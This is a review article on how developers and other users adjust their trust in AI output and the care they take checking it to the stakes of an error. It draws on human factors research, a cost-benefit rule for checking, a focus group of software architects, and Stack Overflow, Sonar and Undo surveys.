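# How people adjust their trust in AI output to the stakes of its use

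## Trust, reliance and the cost of an error

People who use artificial intelligence at work have to decide how much of its output to check, because the drafts, analyses and computer code it produces may contain mistakes, but checking everything would take up much of the time the tools save. Practitioners commonly say they decide according to the consequences of an error. They accept output freely for a script they will run once and delete, and they read it closely when an error would cost money or hurt someone. Whether they actually do this is an empirical question, as is what happens when a script written for one afternoon is still running a year later and customers depend on it. Most of the evidence comes from software development, where people routinely distinguish a discarded experiment from a system in *production*, meaning live use with real users, data or money depending on it.

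The terms for discussing trust in AI and reliance on it are older than the AI tools. They come from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, especially research on autopilots, ships' navigation systems and industrial plants.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. They treat reliance as a behaviour and connect it to trust through a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions lead to behaviour. Other factors, such as workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and lack of time, also influence this sequence. An operator can therefore trust a machine but not use it because setting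 it up takes too long, or distrust it but use it because the shift is short of staff.

Trust in AI output is how far a person expects the output to be right. Reliance is using or following it, whatever the person says about trusting it. Asking developers in a survey whether they trust AI code measures only their trust. A developer who answers "no" and then ships the code unread has low trust and high reliance, and only a record of behaviour would show the reliance.

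People can rely on automation too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, called overreliance on automation *misuse* and its neglect or underuse *disuse*. In Lee and See's example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. In work on AI, the usual terms are *overreliance*, following the AI when it is wrong, and *underreliance*, rejecting or avoiding it when it is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also include delegating a task that one should have kept under overreliance, and they stress that people seldom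 overrely on purpose. Their example is a programmer who accepts a suggestion containing a security hole despite knowing enough to have acted differently.

*Calibration*, in Lee and See's usage, is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Calibrated reliance is the matching behaviour: following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A high rate of reliance does not prove that reliance is calibrated. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that users who accept every suggestion from an accurate system will perform well without distinguishing right suggestions from wrong ones. Trust can also be calibrated for one function of a system but not another. A coding tool might be reliable for database queries but not for handling refunds, and a user with a single overall opinion of the tool will misjudge at least one of these functions.

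Adjusting how thoroughly one checks AI output to the consequences of a mistake may be called *tiering by stakes*. It is a separate skill from judging how often the AI is right. A developer might know exactly which kinds of AI code tend to be faulty and catch most of the faults, but spend the same ten minutes checking a program that renames holiday photographs as one that pays salaries. This developer's reliance is well calibrated, but the tiering is poor. A colleague might accept the photograph program without checking it and spend a whole morning on the payroll program, yet reject sound code there and accept the faulty lines. The colleague tiers well but is poorly calibrated. An experiment that measures one of these skills gives little information about the other.

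### When a check is worth making

The idea that checking should track consequences can be put as a rule. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the output contains a harmful error, d is the share of such errors that the check would catch, L is the loss if an error goes unnoticed, and c is the cost of the check. The left side is the average loss that the check prevents.

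Suppose an AI system writes a script with a 5% chance of a harmful error, and a careful reading catches 80% of such errors but takes $30 worth of somebody's time. On average, the reading saves 4% (0.05 × 0.8) of what an error would cost, so it is worth doing if an error would cost more than $750. For a throwaway script whose failure would cost $50, reading saves only $2 on average, so the user is right to leave it unread. For a production script that could lose $100,000, the same $30 prevents an average loss of $4,000.

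The person who runs throwaway scripts without reading them will still run a faulty one about one time in twenty. Each time counts as overreliance by the definition above, even though the decision not to read the script was sound. Lee and See allow for this, since they hold that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even when some outcomes will be wrong. Overreliance in a study where participants had little to lose is therefore weak evidence of bad judgement.

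Reading is only one kind of check. If a computer can run an automatic test for $1 and the test catches half of the harmful errors, the threshold falls to $40, and even the $50 script is worth testing. In a remark that the programmer Simon Willison republished on his blog in September 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic says he wants a higher bar for production code written by the company's Claude models than for code written by people. The checks he lists are mostly automated, such as test suites, security reviews and programs that look for faults daily. With such checks, a team may verify more than before even if it reads less.

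The rule treats a check as something one does or skips, but people mostly choose how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search with diminishing returns. If an error is present and takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of having found it after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). The best checking time is κ × ln(q/q†), where q is the AI's error rate and q† is the rate below which checking is no longer worthwhile. That threshold is κ divided by the extra time an error takes to deal with if it escapes rather than being found and repaired. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if it escapes, so the threshold is about 0.85%. With a 5% error rate, the best checking time is about 9 minutes. If an escaped error takes ten times as long to deal with, the best checking time rises to about 20 minutes. Ten times the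 stakes can therefore justify only a little more than twice the checking, so good tiering may require only a modest increase in effort.

It is harder to decide whose loss L measures. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang et al., 2026) separates the interests of the worker, who chooses how much effort to put into verification, from those of the institution, which gains or loses by the result. Suppose a failure would cost the employer $100,000 but the employee only $500. The employee has no personal reason to spend $30 on reading the output if doing so saves them only $20 on average. This looks to the employer like a failure to match checking to the stakes, but the employee has applied the rule correctly to a smaller L.

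### Two kinds of drift

People often apply a rule like this only at the start, even though its inputs keep changing. *Drift* is a growing gap between how much checking work gets and how much it needs given its stakes. The same numbers can lead to drift in two ways.

One is drift through *promotion*, in which people come to depend on work that was meant to be throwaway. The $50 script turns out to be useful, a colleague sets it to run every night, and after some months the company's invoices pass through it. L has gone from $50 to $100,000, while the code and its 5% chance of a harmful error have stayed the same. Reading the code is now worth $4,000, but nobody reconsiders whether to read it, because nobody ever decided to put the script into production. The original decision not to read it was correct at the time, which makes it easy to leave unchanged.

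Checking may also cost more by then, because the maker may have forgotten what the script was supposed to do in unusual cases, or left the company. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) cites research finding that people rely on an AI more when checking its output is costly, and an argument that code its programmer never fully understood builds up a comprehension debt. If reading the script at promotion costs $300 instead of $30, the threshold rises from $750 to $7,500. The amount at stake in the invoice script is still well above that. A script with $5,000 at stake falls below it, although it would have been worth reading on the day the AI wrote it.

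Some throwaway work is therefore worth reading at once, because on these figures the prediction that it will be thrown away has to be very reliable. If the $50 script has more than about a 0.7% chance of becoming the $100,000 script without anyone reading it along the way, its expected loss exceeds $750, and the $30 reading is worth paying for on the first day.

The other kind is drift through familiarity, in which the stakes stay the same but the user's estimate of p falls. After months of good output, a developer comes to believe that the AI makes a harmful error 0.5% of the time instead of 5%, and the threshold for reading rises tenfold, again to $7,500. The $100,000 script is still well worth reading, but the developer stops reading scripts with less at stake, such as a $5,000 one, where a reading now seems to save only $20 and costs $30. If the AI really has improved that much, the developer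 is right to stop. If it still makes harmful errors 5% of the time, each skipped reading of a $5,000 script saves $30 but gives up $200.

Users have trouble telling these situations apart because, as Lee and See describe, people may monitor automation less once they trust it highly, so their trust can keep growing even though faults occasionally occur. Showing that the error rate is low also takes many checks. By the formula that Lijo uses, 59 consecutive drafts checked without finding an error are enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 0.5% takes about 600. Drafts that seemed to work but were not checked do not count towards either total.

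In Lijo's model, overestimating the AI's reliability also wastes more time than underestimating it. When errors take 5 minutes to find, believing the AI to be ten times more reliable than it is can lose 33.5 minutes per task once someone has dealt with the missed errors, even though it appears to save about 12 minutes. Believing it to be ten times less reliable loses about 7 minutes. Lijo tested overestimation on an AI reviewer by telling it that the system drafting its briefs erred a tenth as often as it did. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. This fits the model, but it comes from one language model with explicit costs in its instructions, and people may respond differently.

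*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, a paper on older automation, offers a classification that fits the two drifts fairly well. It distinguishes between failing to notice that there is a choice, misjudging what the options are worth, and knowingly taking the worse option. Drift through promotion resembles the first, and drift through familiarity, when it is a mistake, is the second. The two therefore need different remedies. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) proposes studying mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the system's estimated accuracy. Some software architects similarly set the amount of review by "blast radius", or how far the damage from a failure can spread. A rule that depends on L alone keeps the same checks in place when the estimate of p falls, though some of them will be needless if the AI has in fact improved. Such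 a rule does not correct drift through promotion unless somebody measures L again.

### Vibe coding

"Vibe coding" has made these questions pressing in software. The programmer Andrej Karpathy coined the term in a post on X in February 2025 to describe how he was working. He told an AI what he wanted, accepted every change without reading it, and pasted any error messages back in until the program mostly worked. The aim was to "forget that the code even exists". In the post, which Fowler (2026) reprints in *Vibe Coding*, he also tied his approval of the method to low stakes, calling it "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

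Many people dropped the limit and came to use "vibe coding" for any programming in which AI writes the code. Fowler keeps the term for building software without looking at the code, and uses "agentic programming" where the AI writes everything but programmers review it and care about its structure. He would confine vibe coding to disposable software used only by its author or a close group who understand the risks. Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, gave beginners a similar test, asking whether bugs could harm anyone and whether the program involves passwords, private data or services that charge by use.

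Such limits depend on people knowing which kind of project they are working on. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, analysed more than eight hours of video of developers who said they were vibe coding, and concluded that the practice blurs the line between a prototype and the first stages of production, because a working program exists almost from the start. One developer built a web application for international students looking for jobs, with user accounts and card payments, and planned to make money from it, but said it did not need to be "production ready". The videos also show some signs of adjustment. All the developers reviewed code at least lightly, and Sarkar and Drosos suggested, based on one session, that programmers might accept code quickly early on and grow more critical as a project develops. But these were four experienced programmers performing for an audience, too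 few and too unusual to show what most people do.

Willison's posts show that he checked AI output less as his confidence in it rose. In March 2025 his rule for production code was to commit nothing he could not explain to somebody else. By October he suspected, with some discomfort, that a key skill in using *coding agents*, AI systems that edit files and run commands themselves, was sensing when not every line needed close review. In May 2026 he reported in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* that he no longer reviewed every line, even for production code.

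Willison's defence is that managers in large organisations do not read the code behind other teams' services; they try the service and look inside when something breaks. He also raises the objection that a coding agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose. He sees in his own habits an element of "normalization of deviance", a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan that he had explained in an earlier post. It describes how organisations that relax their safety standards and get away with it come to treat the relaxed standard as normal. But his confidence rests on routine jobs, such as a web service that runs a database query and returns the result, which he expects the agent to get right every time. By August 2026 he was arguing that reading every line had never been the most effective way to validate a change. His changing views could be a sound response to better tools or a drift through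 familiarity. He reports an impression of steady success but no count of errors, so his evidence cannot show which.

Karpathy's weekend projects and Willison's production code raise two questions about what people do in practice. Do they check AI output more when the stakes are higher? And do they start checking work they once had good reason to leave unread when others come to depend on it?

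## Software architects describe their rule, July 2026

Software architects decide how a system divides into parts, which technologies it uses and how the parts communicate. Coding agents now propose and carry out such decisions, so architects have to judge proposals that may shape a system for years. In July 2026, a group of architects, developers and researchers at EuroPLoP, a European conference on software design patterns, discussed how they do this. They said their general rule is to match their level of trust to the stakes.

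*What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) describes a 90-minute session attended by 22 people. That was too many for an ordinary focus group, so it ran as a moderated discussion in which 19 of them spoke. Of the 18 people who returned a questionnaire, 12 held academic posts and six worked in industry, and their median experience of software development was 14 years. The moderators drew their questions from three earlier interviews with practitioners. Afterwards the first author arranged the transcript by theme, and all three researchers checked the result against their notes. They did not systematically label the transcript's passages (formal coding), but five participants read the findings and confirmed them.

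### The rule and the checks that go with it

The group agreed that people can accept a low-consequence proposal they don't fully understand, as long as it seems plausible, but should verify a high-consequence one thoroughly. One participant would accept a proposal without fully understanding it "if I can estimate that the blast radius is more or less [bounded]". Another, speaking of a database with ten million users, said, "The closer I go to production [...] the more scared I am."

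For consequential decisions, participants said they try a proposal out before relying on it. Automated checks depend less on the stakes. Participants run the same tests and code-quality tools on AI code as on human code, with what one called "the same level of distrust". This fits the checking rule, which favours low-effort tests even for minor work. One participant also sometimes passes requirements between AI models and has them criticise each other's work, but did not link this to the stakes.

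A passing test is weaker evidence when an AI wrote both the code and the test. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* that tests generated along with the code are no longer independent evidence, because somebody still has to check that they capture what the user wanted. If the AI has misunderstood a refund policy, its code and tests may contain the same misunderstanding.

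### Criticality compared with the checking rule

One participant refined the rule by defining *criticality* as the combination of uncertainty and cost of change, and nobody dissented. Van Heesch and colleagues present criticality as the universal criterion for how much autonomy to give an AI and how much of its work to verify, for both single decisions and whole systems. The definition resembles the checking rule, p × d × L > c, but the terms do not match exactly.

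Uncertainty corresponds roughly to p, the chance of a harmful error. But an architect can be uncertain about many other things, such as how many users the system will have in two years. Also, p can be high even when uncertainty is low. If a developer knows that an agent mishandles time zones in half of its scripts, p is 50%, though the developer has little uncertainty about the agent.

Cost of change is only part of L, the loss if an error goes unnoticed. In architecture it is often the larger part, because a company that picks the wrong database may need a year to replace it. In other work, the damage can happen before anyone fixes the error. An engineer can correct a one-line mistake in access settings within a minute, but the correction won't undo a leak of customer records. The group used "cost of change" and "blast radius" interchangeably, but that line has a trivial cost of change and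 an enormous blast radius, so the two measures can put it in different tiers.

The definition also leaves out d, the share of errors a check would catch, and c, the cost of the check. Two changes may be equally critical even though a $1 test would catch most errors in one and only a week of expert reading would catch them in the other. A team can use criticality to decide which changes to worry about, but it still has to work out which checks are worth their cost.

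Cost of change is useful as a criterion because it rises as other people build on a decision. A prototype's data format is easy to change on the first day but hard to change once four other programs read it. A team that regularly reassessed criticality would therefore notice when a prototype had gradually come into more critical use.

### Estimating the damage from something one does not understand

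The rule lets people skip understanding a proposal if its blast radius is small, but they may need to understand the proposal to know how large its blast radius is. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 developers at a large software company. One developer described such a case, in which an AI-written change fixed a problem but would have introduced a fault in the way everyone views their mail almost all of the time. The team realised this only after the change had entered the shared code.

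A small chance of having misjudged the blast radius matters as much as a small chance of promotion. A developer who expects a faulty script to cost $200 would skip the $30 reading. But if there is a 1% chance that the script touches something the developer overlooked, with $100,000 at stake, the reading is worth doing.

Containing code limits the damage it can do, even if nobody understands it. One participant did not mind not knowing how a component worked internally "if it's contained, and I can measure" its properties from outside. A script that works on a copy of the data, and has no password for the live database, cannot delete the live database whatever its code contains. The estimate of possible damage then depends on the container, which is usually simpler to inspect than the script. Promoting a script to more serious use often means removing the container, for example when a colleague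 gives the script the live password so that it can run every night. The estimate no longer holds at that point, so it would be a natural time to read the code.

### Autonomy and accountability

Participants would give AI more autonomy in less critical work, but some limits did not vary from case to case. One participant described a document of architectural rules that both people and AI systems work from but only people may edit. The group also insisted that a person answer for the result. "It should never be 'the AI did it'", one participant said, and another, speaking from a legal perspective, wanted a human "who I can punish".

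This kind of accountability brings the employee's L closer to the employer's, which gives the employee more reason to check. But participants doubted that one person could answer for a very large system managed by AI. The alternatives they saw were to employ enough staff to oversee the system or to have the AI company pay for the damage. If the AI company paid, customers would have less reason to check, because they would no longer bear the whole loss.

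### Cognitive debt

The group's main worry about accepting work without understanding it was *cognitive debt*, a term modelled on technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in code create later. A participant used it for the knowledge people lose about a system when an AI does the work. Van Heesch and colleagues distinguish this from losing a skill. A developer may still program well but no longer know how the company's billing system works.

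They suggest that the debt builds up in three ways. People accept plausible decisions without learning the reasons for them. They engage with other decisions too briefly to remember them. And when an agent often asks for permission, they fall into "fly-by approval", agreeing without thinking, as people do with cookie banners. A survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) supports the third. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% still often approved some type of agent action without close review.

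Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, notes that no one person has ever had to understand an entire software system, and describes cognitive debt as gaps in understanding that accumulate across a team. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources. They used a definition that compares what people understand with what their work requires them to understand. By that definition, a throwaway script that nobody understands carries almost no debt. Once the script goes into production, somebody has to be able to repair it, so the debt appears even though nobody has forgotten anything. The review also found that the debt can grow unnoticed while the code works and its tests pass.

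*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) gives some idea of the size of the effect. In the experiment, 35 students, academic staff and developers each wrote one short Java program themselves and produced another with an AI chat tool. The experimenters then planted errors in both. On average, participants found 11% more of the errors in the code they had written themselves, and worked 20% faster. Generated code therefore has a lower d and a higher c in the checking rule. If the $30 reading changed by about these amounts, the threshold for reading would rise from $750 to roughly $1,000.

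The difference is modest, but participants searched for the errors in the same session they produced the code in, and each program was a single short method. The gap could be wider after six months and in a large system, but the experiment did not test this. Participants who relied heavily on the AI and engaged little with the task also understood much less than the others.

Cognitive debt is a problem for the architects' rule because the rule applies to one proposal at a time. A team may be right to accept each of fifty small proposals, yet accepting them all can leave it unable to verify an important fifty-first. The group did not resolve this. Some participants were content to accept proposals with bounded risk, while others insisted on fully understanding every decision, so they agreed on the rule less fully than the phrase "universal criterion" suggests.

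### What developers say and what they do

The focus group is good evidence of what its members regard as sound practice but much weaker evidence of what they do, because they described their habits in front of peers and nobody watched them work. Of the 18 who returned the questionnaire, six rated themselves novices with AI tools and eight intermediate. Five used AI only occasionally. The conference also attracts people who like to reflect on how they design software, so they may be more careful than most.

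Developers have described much the same rule for years. Wang et al. (2024), in *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, interviewed 17 engineers at a large technology company in the summer of 2022, when GitHub Copilot suggested code as they typed. One trusted it for proof-of-concept projects but not in an "actual production setting". Developers would give it only a "suggestive" role where errors could affect millions of customers. Copilot typically suggested anything from part of a line to a whole function, so reviewing a suggestion took far less work than reviewing what a coding agent produces today.

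Developers say they still follow the rule when they use agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 17 experienced users, 12 at the same large technology organisation. One was happy to let an agent "just run wild" on a demo whose design did not matter. Another read and approved every line of serious software, partly because colleagues in meetings would rely on knowing exactly how it worked.

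But *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* also describes checks that may be less thorough than they appear. Some developers treated passing tests as proof that code was correct, and one felt more confident when two agents gave similar answers, though two agents can share a mistake. Another shipped a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit". That is the effort high stakes call for, but someone new to a language will miss errors that an expert would catch. Tiering by stakes increases the time spent on a check but doesn't guarantee a high d.

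Developers observed at work followed the rule only partly. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers work with agents for 45 minutes each. Nine carefully reviewed every change. They included all five working on production software, as the rule predicts, but also one building a card game and another making an app to display file histories. Three did not necessarily read the code and judged it largely by how the program behaved. One of these was building a login system, where a mistake can let intruders in. The remaining developer wrote the code himself.

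Familiarity with the work predicted who reviewed every change better than the stakes did. All nine who reviewed every change were working within their expertise, and the three who did not were working outside it. Skipping the code may have been partly reasonable, since reading unfamiliar code takes longer and catches fewer problems. But people working outside their expertise are also less able to judge how much damage a mistake could do. The sample can't show whether familiarity or stakes matters more, because it covers only thirteen people, observed once each, and everyone working on production software was also working within their expertise.

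Some developers apply the rule earlier, when deciding whether to use an agent at all. In a survey of 99 experienced developers, also by Huang and colleagues, eight called agents unsuitable for high-stakes or privacy-sensitive tasks and none called them suitable. For prototypes and small projects, 12 called them suitable and none called them unsuitable. Researchers who look only at how people check AI output will miss this kind of tiering, because the riskiest work never reaches the AI.

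*From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) compared what developers said with what they did. The researchers interviewed 15 professionals, and several said review tends to be stricter for code headed for production than for internal or experimental work. Fourteen then did a programming task with an AI tool. None mentioned security in their first prompt, and only two caught security problems that the instructions had not pointed out. One of the two noticed that the AI's code would let any user change anyone else's profile. Participants who had described treating the AI like a junior engineer, whose work needs checking, did not consistently act that way.

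However, nothing the participants wrote was going into production. One who was satisfied with the result said that "in actual job life, I wouldn't be". The architects' rule recommends light checking when almost nothing is at stake, so people who adjust their checking to the stakes and people who never check for security could behave the same way here.

The code reviewers whom Newman and colleagues interviewed used to decide how closely to read a change partly by its author's record and seniority, which indicated how likely the change was to contain errors. Now they often cannot tell how much of a change its author wrote or even read, and one said that every change needs as much scrutiny as an intern's would get. They can still go by the stakes, and 36% of respondents to an accompanying survey reported assessing risk to decide how much attention to give a change.

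AI has also increased the number and size of the changes waiting for review, and one interviewee said many people approve them as a formality. When reviewers have more changes to read in the same hours, reading one closely leaves less time for the others, so c rises for all of them. Even reviewers who correctly rank changes by their stakes may then read the important ones less thoroughly than before.

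## Developer surveys: stated distrust and actual checking

Interviews and observation sessions cover a dozen or two developers. Surveys reach thousands, but they depend on what people report about themselves. The largest is the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers. In 2026, its answer options let developers say when they trust AI as well as how much.

### Trust with conditions

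Stack Overflow (2026) asked how much respondents trusted "the output from AI tools or AI agents as part of your workflow". Each of the 14,304 people who answered could pick one option.

| When the respondent trusts AI output | Share |
|---|---|
| When it is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
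| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or does not use AI | 0.5% |

About a third of the developers chose one of the two answers that set a limit by the stakes, roughly five times as many as would trust AI with important decisions. So the rule the architects described is common among developers too. The true share is probably higher, because respondents could choose only one answer, and someone who trusts only easily verified output may also keep AI away from important decisions.

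The most popular answer concerns how easy the output is to check. In the checking rule, p × d × L > c, ease of checking affects d and c, while the stakes are L. A developer following this answer could treat a payroll program and a photograph program alike, as long as both were easy to test. The answer also mixes trust with reliance. Someone who has verified the output no longer needs much trust in the AI that wrote it, so many of the 48% may mean only that they are willing to use what they can check.

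Stack Overflow's commentary on the results goes beyond the answers. It describes the 48% as trusting AI only for "low risk, easily verifiable tasks", although the answer they chose did not mention risk. It also reports that more than 87% had some level of trust, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The 87% is the sum of four answers, including "low-risk work tasks only".

A year earlier, Stack Overflow (2025) had instead asked how much developers trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools", and offered no conditions. Of 33,244 respondents, 3.1% highly trusted it, 29.6% somewhat trusted it, 26.1% somewhat distrusted it and 19.6% highly distrusted it. Because the questions differed, a developer could have moved from the distrustful group in 2025 to the trusting group in 2026 without changing their mind. Someone who thinks AI code is often wrong, and so uses it only where errors are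 harmless, could have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "low-risk tasks only" in 2026.

The comparison between 2024 and 2025 is better, though imperfect. Stack Overflow (2025) reported that 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI output in 2025, up from 31% in 2024. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) attributes part of the change in the trust answers to a neutral option added in 2025. But a neutral option would normally draw people away from both trust and distrust, so it is a poor explanation for a 15-point rise in distrust.

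The mix of respondents may also have changed. Our World in Data notes that respondents are not a random sample, since people who use Stack Overflow often are more likely to see the survey. Trust also differs widely by country. In 2025, 56% of respondents in India trusted AI tools, compared with 22% in Germany. If Indian respondents replaced Germans in a tenth of the sample, overall trust would rise by 3.4 points. A shift of that kind could explain a small change between years, but could hardly explain one of 15 points.

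The dates of the surveys also matter because the tools were changing quickly. According to ADTmag (2026), the 2025 survey ran from 29 May to 23 June and drew 49,009 responses. *Программисты подсели на ИИ, но верить ему по-прежнему боятся* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, says the next one ran from 23 June to 5 August 2026 and drew 30,903. Developers in the later survey were judging newer tools, and many more of them were using agents, so any rise in their trust may have been justified by improvements in the tools.

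### Tasks that developers keep from AI

Stack Overflow's survey provides some evidence about behaviour because it asks which tasks people use AI for. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those developing with AI used it to generate code in areas they knew well and 61% used it for debugging, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems.

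The question was about who deploys the code, so the answers don't measure how much AI-written code runs in production. The result still looks like tiering by stakes, and the company's blog presents it that way, saying that developers stop using AI when code reaches a production server. If a developer has an AI write a payment function, glances at it and then installs it on the live system by hand, the survey records no use of AI in production, even though the AI's code is running there.

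The 2025 survey had a similar result. Counts rebuilt from all five possible answers suggest that about 65% of developers who answered about deployment and monitoring had no plans to use AI for it, compared with about 24% for writing code. Stack Overflow reported 76% for deployment and monitoring, which is too high because it is a percentage of the 25,349 people who ruled out AI for at least one task and excludes those who ruled it out for none.

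A large difference remains after the correction. Caution about the stakes is one likely reason, and it fits the smaller survey by Huang and colleagues, in which developers called agents unsuitable for high-stakes tasks. But the difference could also arise without developers adjusting their trust to the stakes, because many companies restrict who may access live systems, and many already deploy software with ordinary scripts that leave an AI little to do.

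Stack Overflow also asked in 2025 whether vibe coding was part of respondents' professional work. About 78% said no and 15% said yes to some degree. Stack Overflow defined vibe coding as generating software from prompts, which does not require leaving the code unread. In the same survey, about 47% said that AI already did some or most of their code writing, so many of them must have rejected the label while doing something close to what the definition describes. The question excluded hobby projects, and there was no matching question about private ones, so the result cannot show whether developers keep vibe coding away from serious software.

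For agents, the closest measure of checking is how much freedom people give them. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a late April 2026 poll of 1,100 developers and other professionals. Of those polled, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making system changes without approval.

Such limits can prevent serious damage, but they do little if people give the fly-by approval described earlier. The 60% is also an average over all of a person's work. It could include developers who require approval on live systems but not for prototypes, as well as developers who use one setting for everything and click "approve" each time.

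### "Not fully trusted" and "not always checked"

Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, asked about distrust and checking in the same survey. It polled more than 1,100 professional developers for its 2026 report. Sonar states the two main results as follows: 96% don't fully trust that AI-generated code is functionally correct, and 48% say they always check AI-generated or AI-assisted code before committing it. (To *commit* code is to record a change in a project's history.)

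Sonar's 96% is high mostly because it includes everyone who does not "fully" trust AI output, even a developer who expects one harmful error in a thousand scripts. Similarly, 97% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2025 survey did not "highly" trust AI output, but fewer than half actively distrusted it, and nearly a third trusted it to some extent. Sonar's figure is believable, but it does not show widespread suspicion.

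The word "always" matters as much for the 48%. A developer who checks 99 changes out of 100 is counted outside that group, along with one who checks none. ITPro left the word out when it reported that fewer than half of developers "say they review it before committing". Given Sonar's wording, it could still be true that every developer surveyed reviews most of what they commit.

Code that a developer commits without checking may still be checked before it reaches production. Developers often commit code on their own machines several times a day, before colleagues review it and automated tests run. Some commit unfinished work to avoid losing it. Skipping a check at that point is a problem only if nobody checks the code later, or if everyone assumes that somebody else has.

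In Sonar's survey, 96% of developers lack full trust in AI code and 52% don't always check it, so at least 48% must do both. These answers are consistent, since the checking rule allows a developer who doubts AI code to leave a low-stakes script unread. Sonar, however, presents the combination as a gap that companies need to close.

The surveys also suggest why some developers might skip a check they think worthwhile in principle. In Sonar's survey, 38% said that reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 66% complained of AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite". Such errors are harder to spot than code that fails immediately, so a check catches fewer of them. The extra effort (a higher c) and the lower chance of catching an error (a lower d) both make checking less worthwhile, even for someone whose distrust is growing.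 It may be more sensible to find a better check or avoid AI for the task, and neither would raise the share of developers who always check.

### Why an average cannot show tiering

Suppose three developers each produce 100 pieces of AI code in a year, of which 80 are throwaway and 20 go into production. Each developer checks 48 of the 100.

| Developer | Throwaway code checked | Production code checked | Total checked |
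|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 28 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 48% |
| Ben | 38 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 48% |
| Carla | 48 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 48% |

Ana follows the architects' rule. Ben checks about half of everything, regardless of the stakes. Carla does the opposite of what the rule recommends, perhaps because her throwaway scripts are short and pleasant to read while her production changes are long. All three would give the same answer in a survey that covered only how much AI code they checked.

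Sonar's figure is even less informative about tiering, because it measures the share of developers who always check rather than the share of code they check. Ana, Ben and Carla would all answer that they don't always check. If every developer wrote some throwaway code and skipped checks only there, the figure would be zero, and perfect tiering would look like universal carelessness. A figure of 100% would mean that developers were doing checks that are wasteful under the rule, unless those checks were very quick.

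Averages over time can mislead in the same way. A developer who checks all production code and a tenth of throwaway code checks 55% of the total if the work is split evenly between the two. If AI makes experiments so easy that throwaway code grows to 80% of the work, the share checked drops to 28%, even though the developer treats each kind as before. The average could therefore fall because developers are writing more prototypes, or stay steady while they check less of their production code.

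Sonar's *State of Code report series* notes that developers use AI across all kinds of software projects, including mission-critical services, and that fewer than half always verify its code. Unverified AI code may well be entering mission-critical services, but these findings don't establish that, because they would also appear if developers used AI everywhere and skipped verification only in their prototypes.

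In *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually*, Daws (2026) reports that manual checks still control what reaches production, even though agents now rank among developers' top tools for writing and testing code. This supports the idea that people check AI output when they put it to serious use, but it does not show how thorough those checks are, since even a tired reviewer's approval counts as one.

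### Code that has already reached production

Undo, which sells debugging tools, avoided part of this problem by asking about code in production. In July and August 2026, it surveyed 300 leaders at firms that build mission-critical software. They said 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it.

Throwaway scripts cannot explain this figure, because they never reach production. Given the choice of firms, much of the code would probably have had serious consequences if it failed. The result therefore applies only to the upper tier, where the architects' rule calls for thorough verification. If the figure is roughly right, teams often don't fully understand the code that practitioners say is most important to understand.

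There is reason to doubt that this estimate is right, or that it means what it seems to. The respondents were estimating a share of code across whole teams, and a leader rarely knows what a developer understood about a particular change. Some may have guessed from the number of incidents or from what developers told them. Others may have turned a general worry about AI into a percentage.

Understanding code is also different from verifying it, since a team can test a component heavily, limit what it can access and release it without knowing how every part works. Teams did this with outside software libraries long before AI, and the architects in the focus group accepted it for components they could contain and measure. The figure would be more alarming if it described code that nobody had tested or reviewed. The word "fully" is also a problem, as it is in Sonar's question, because few people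 fully understand even a large system they wrote themselves.

Firms that build mission-critical software also produce plenty of ordinary software. A company that makes aircraft controls, for example, may also have a staff holiday calendar in production. If most of the poorly understood code were in software like the calendar, the 35% figure would be consistent with developers checking code more carefully when the stakes are higher.

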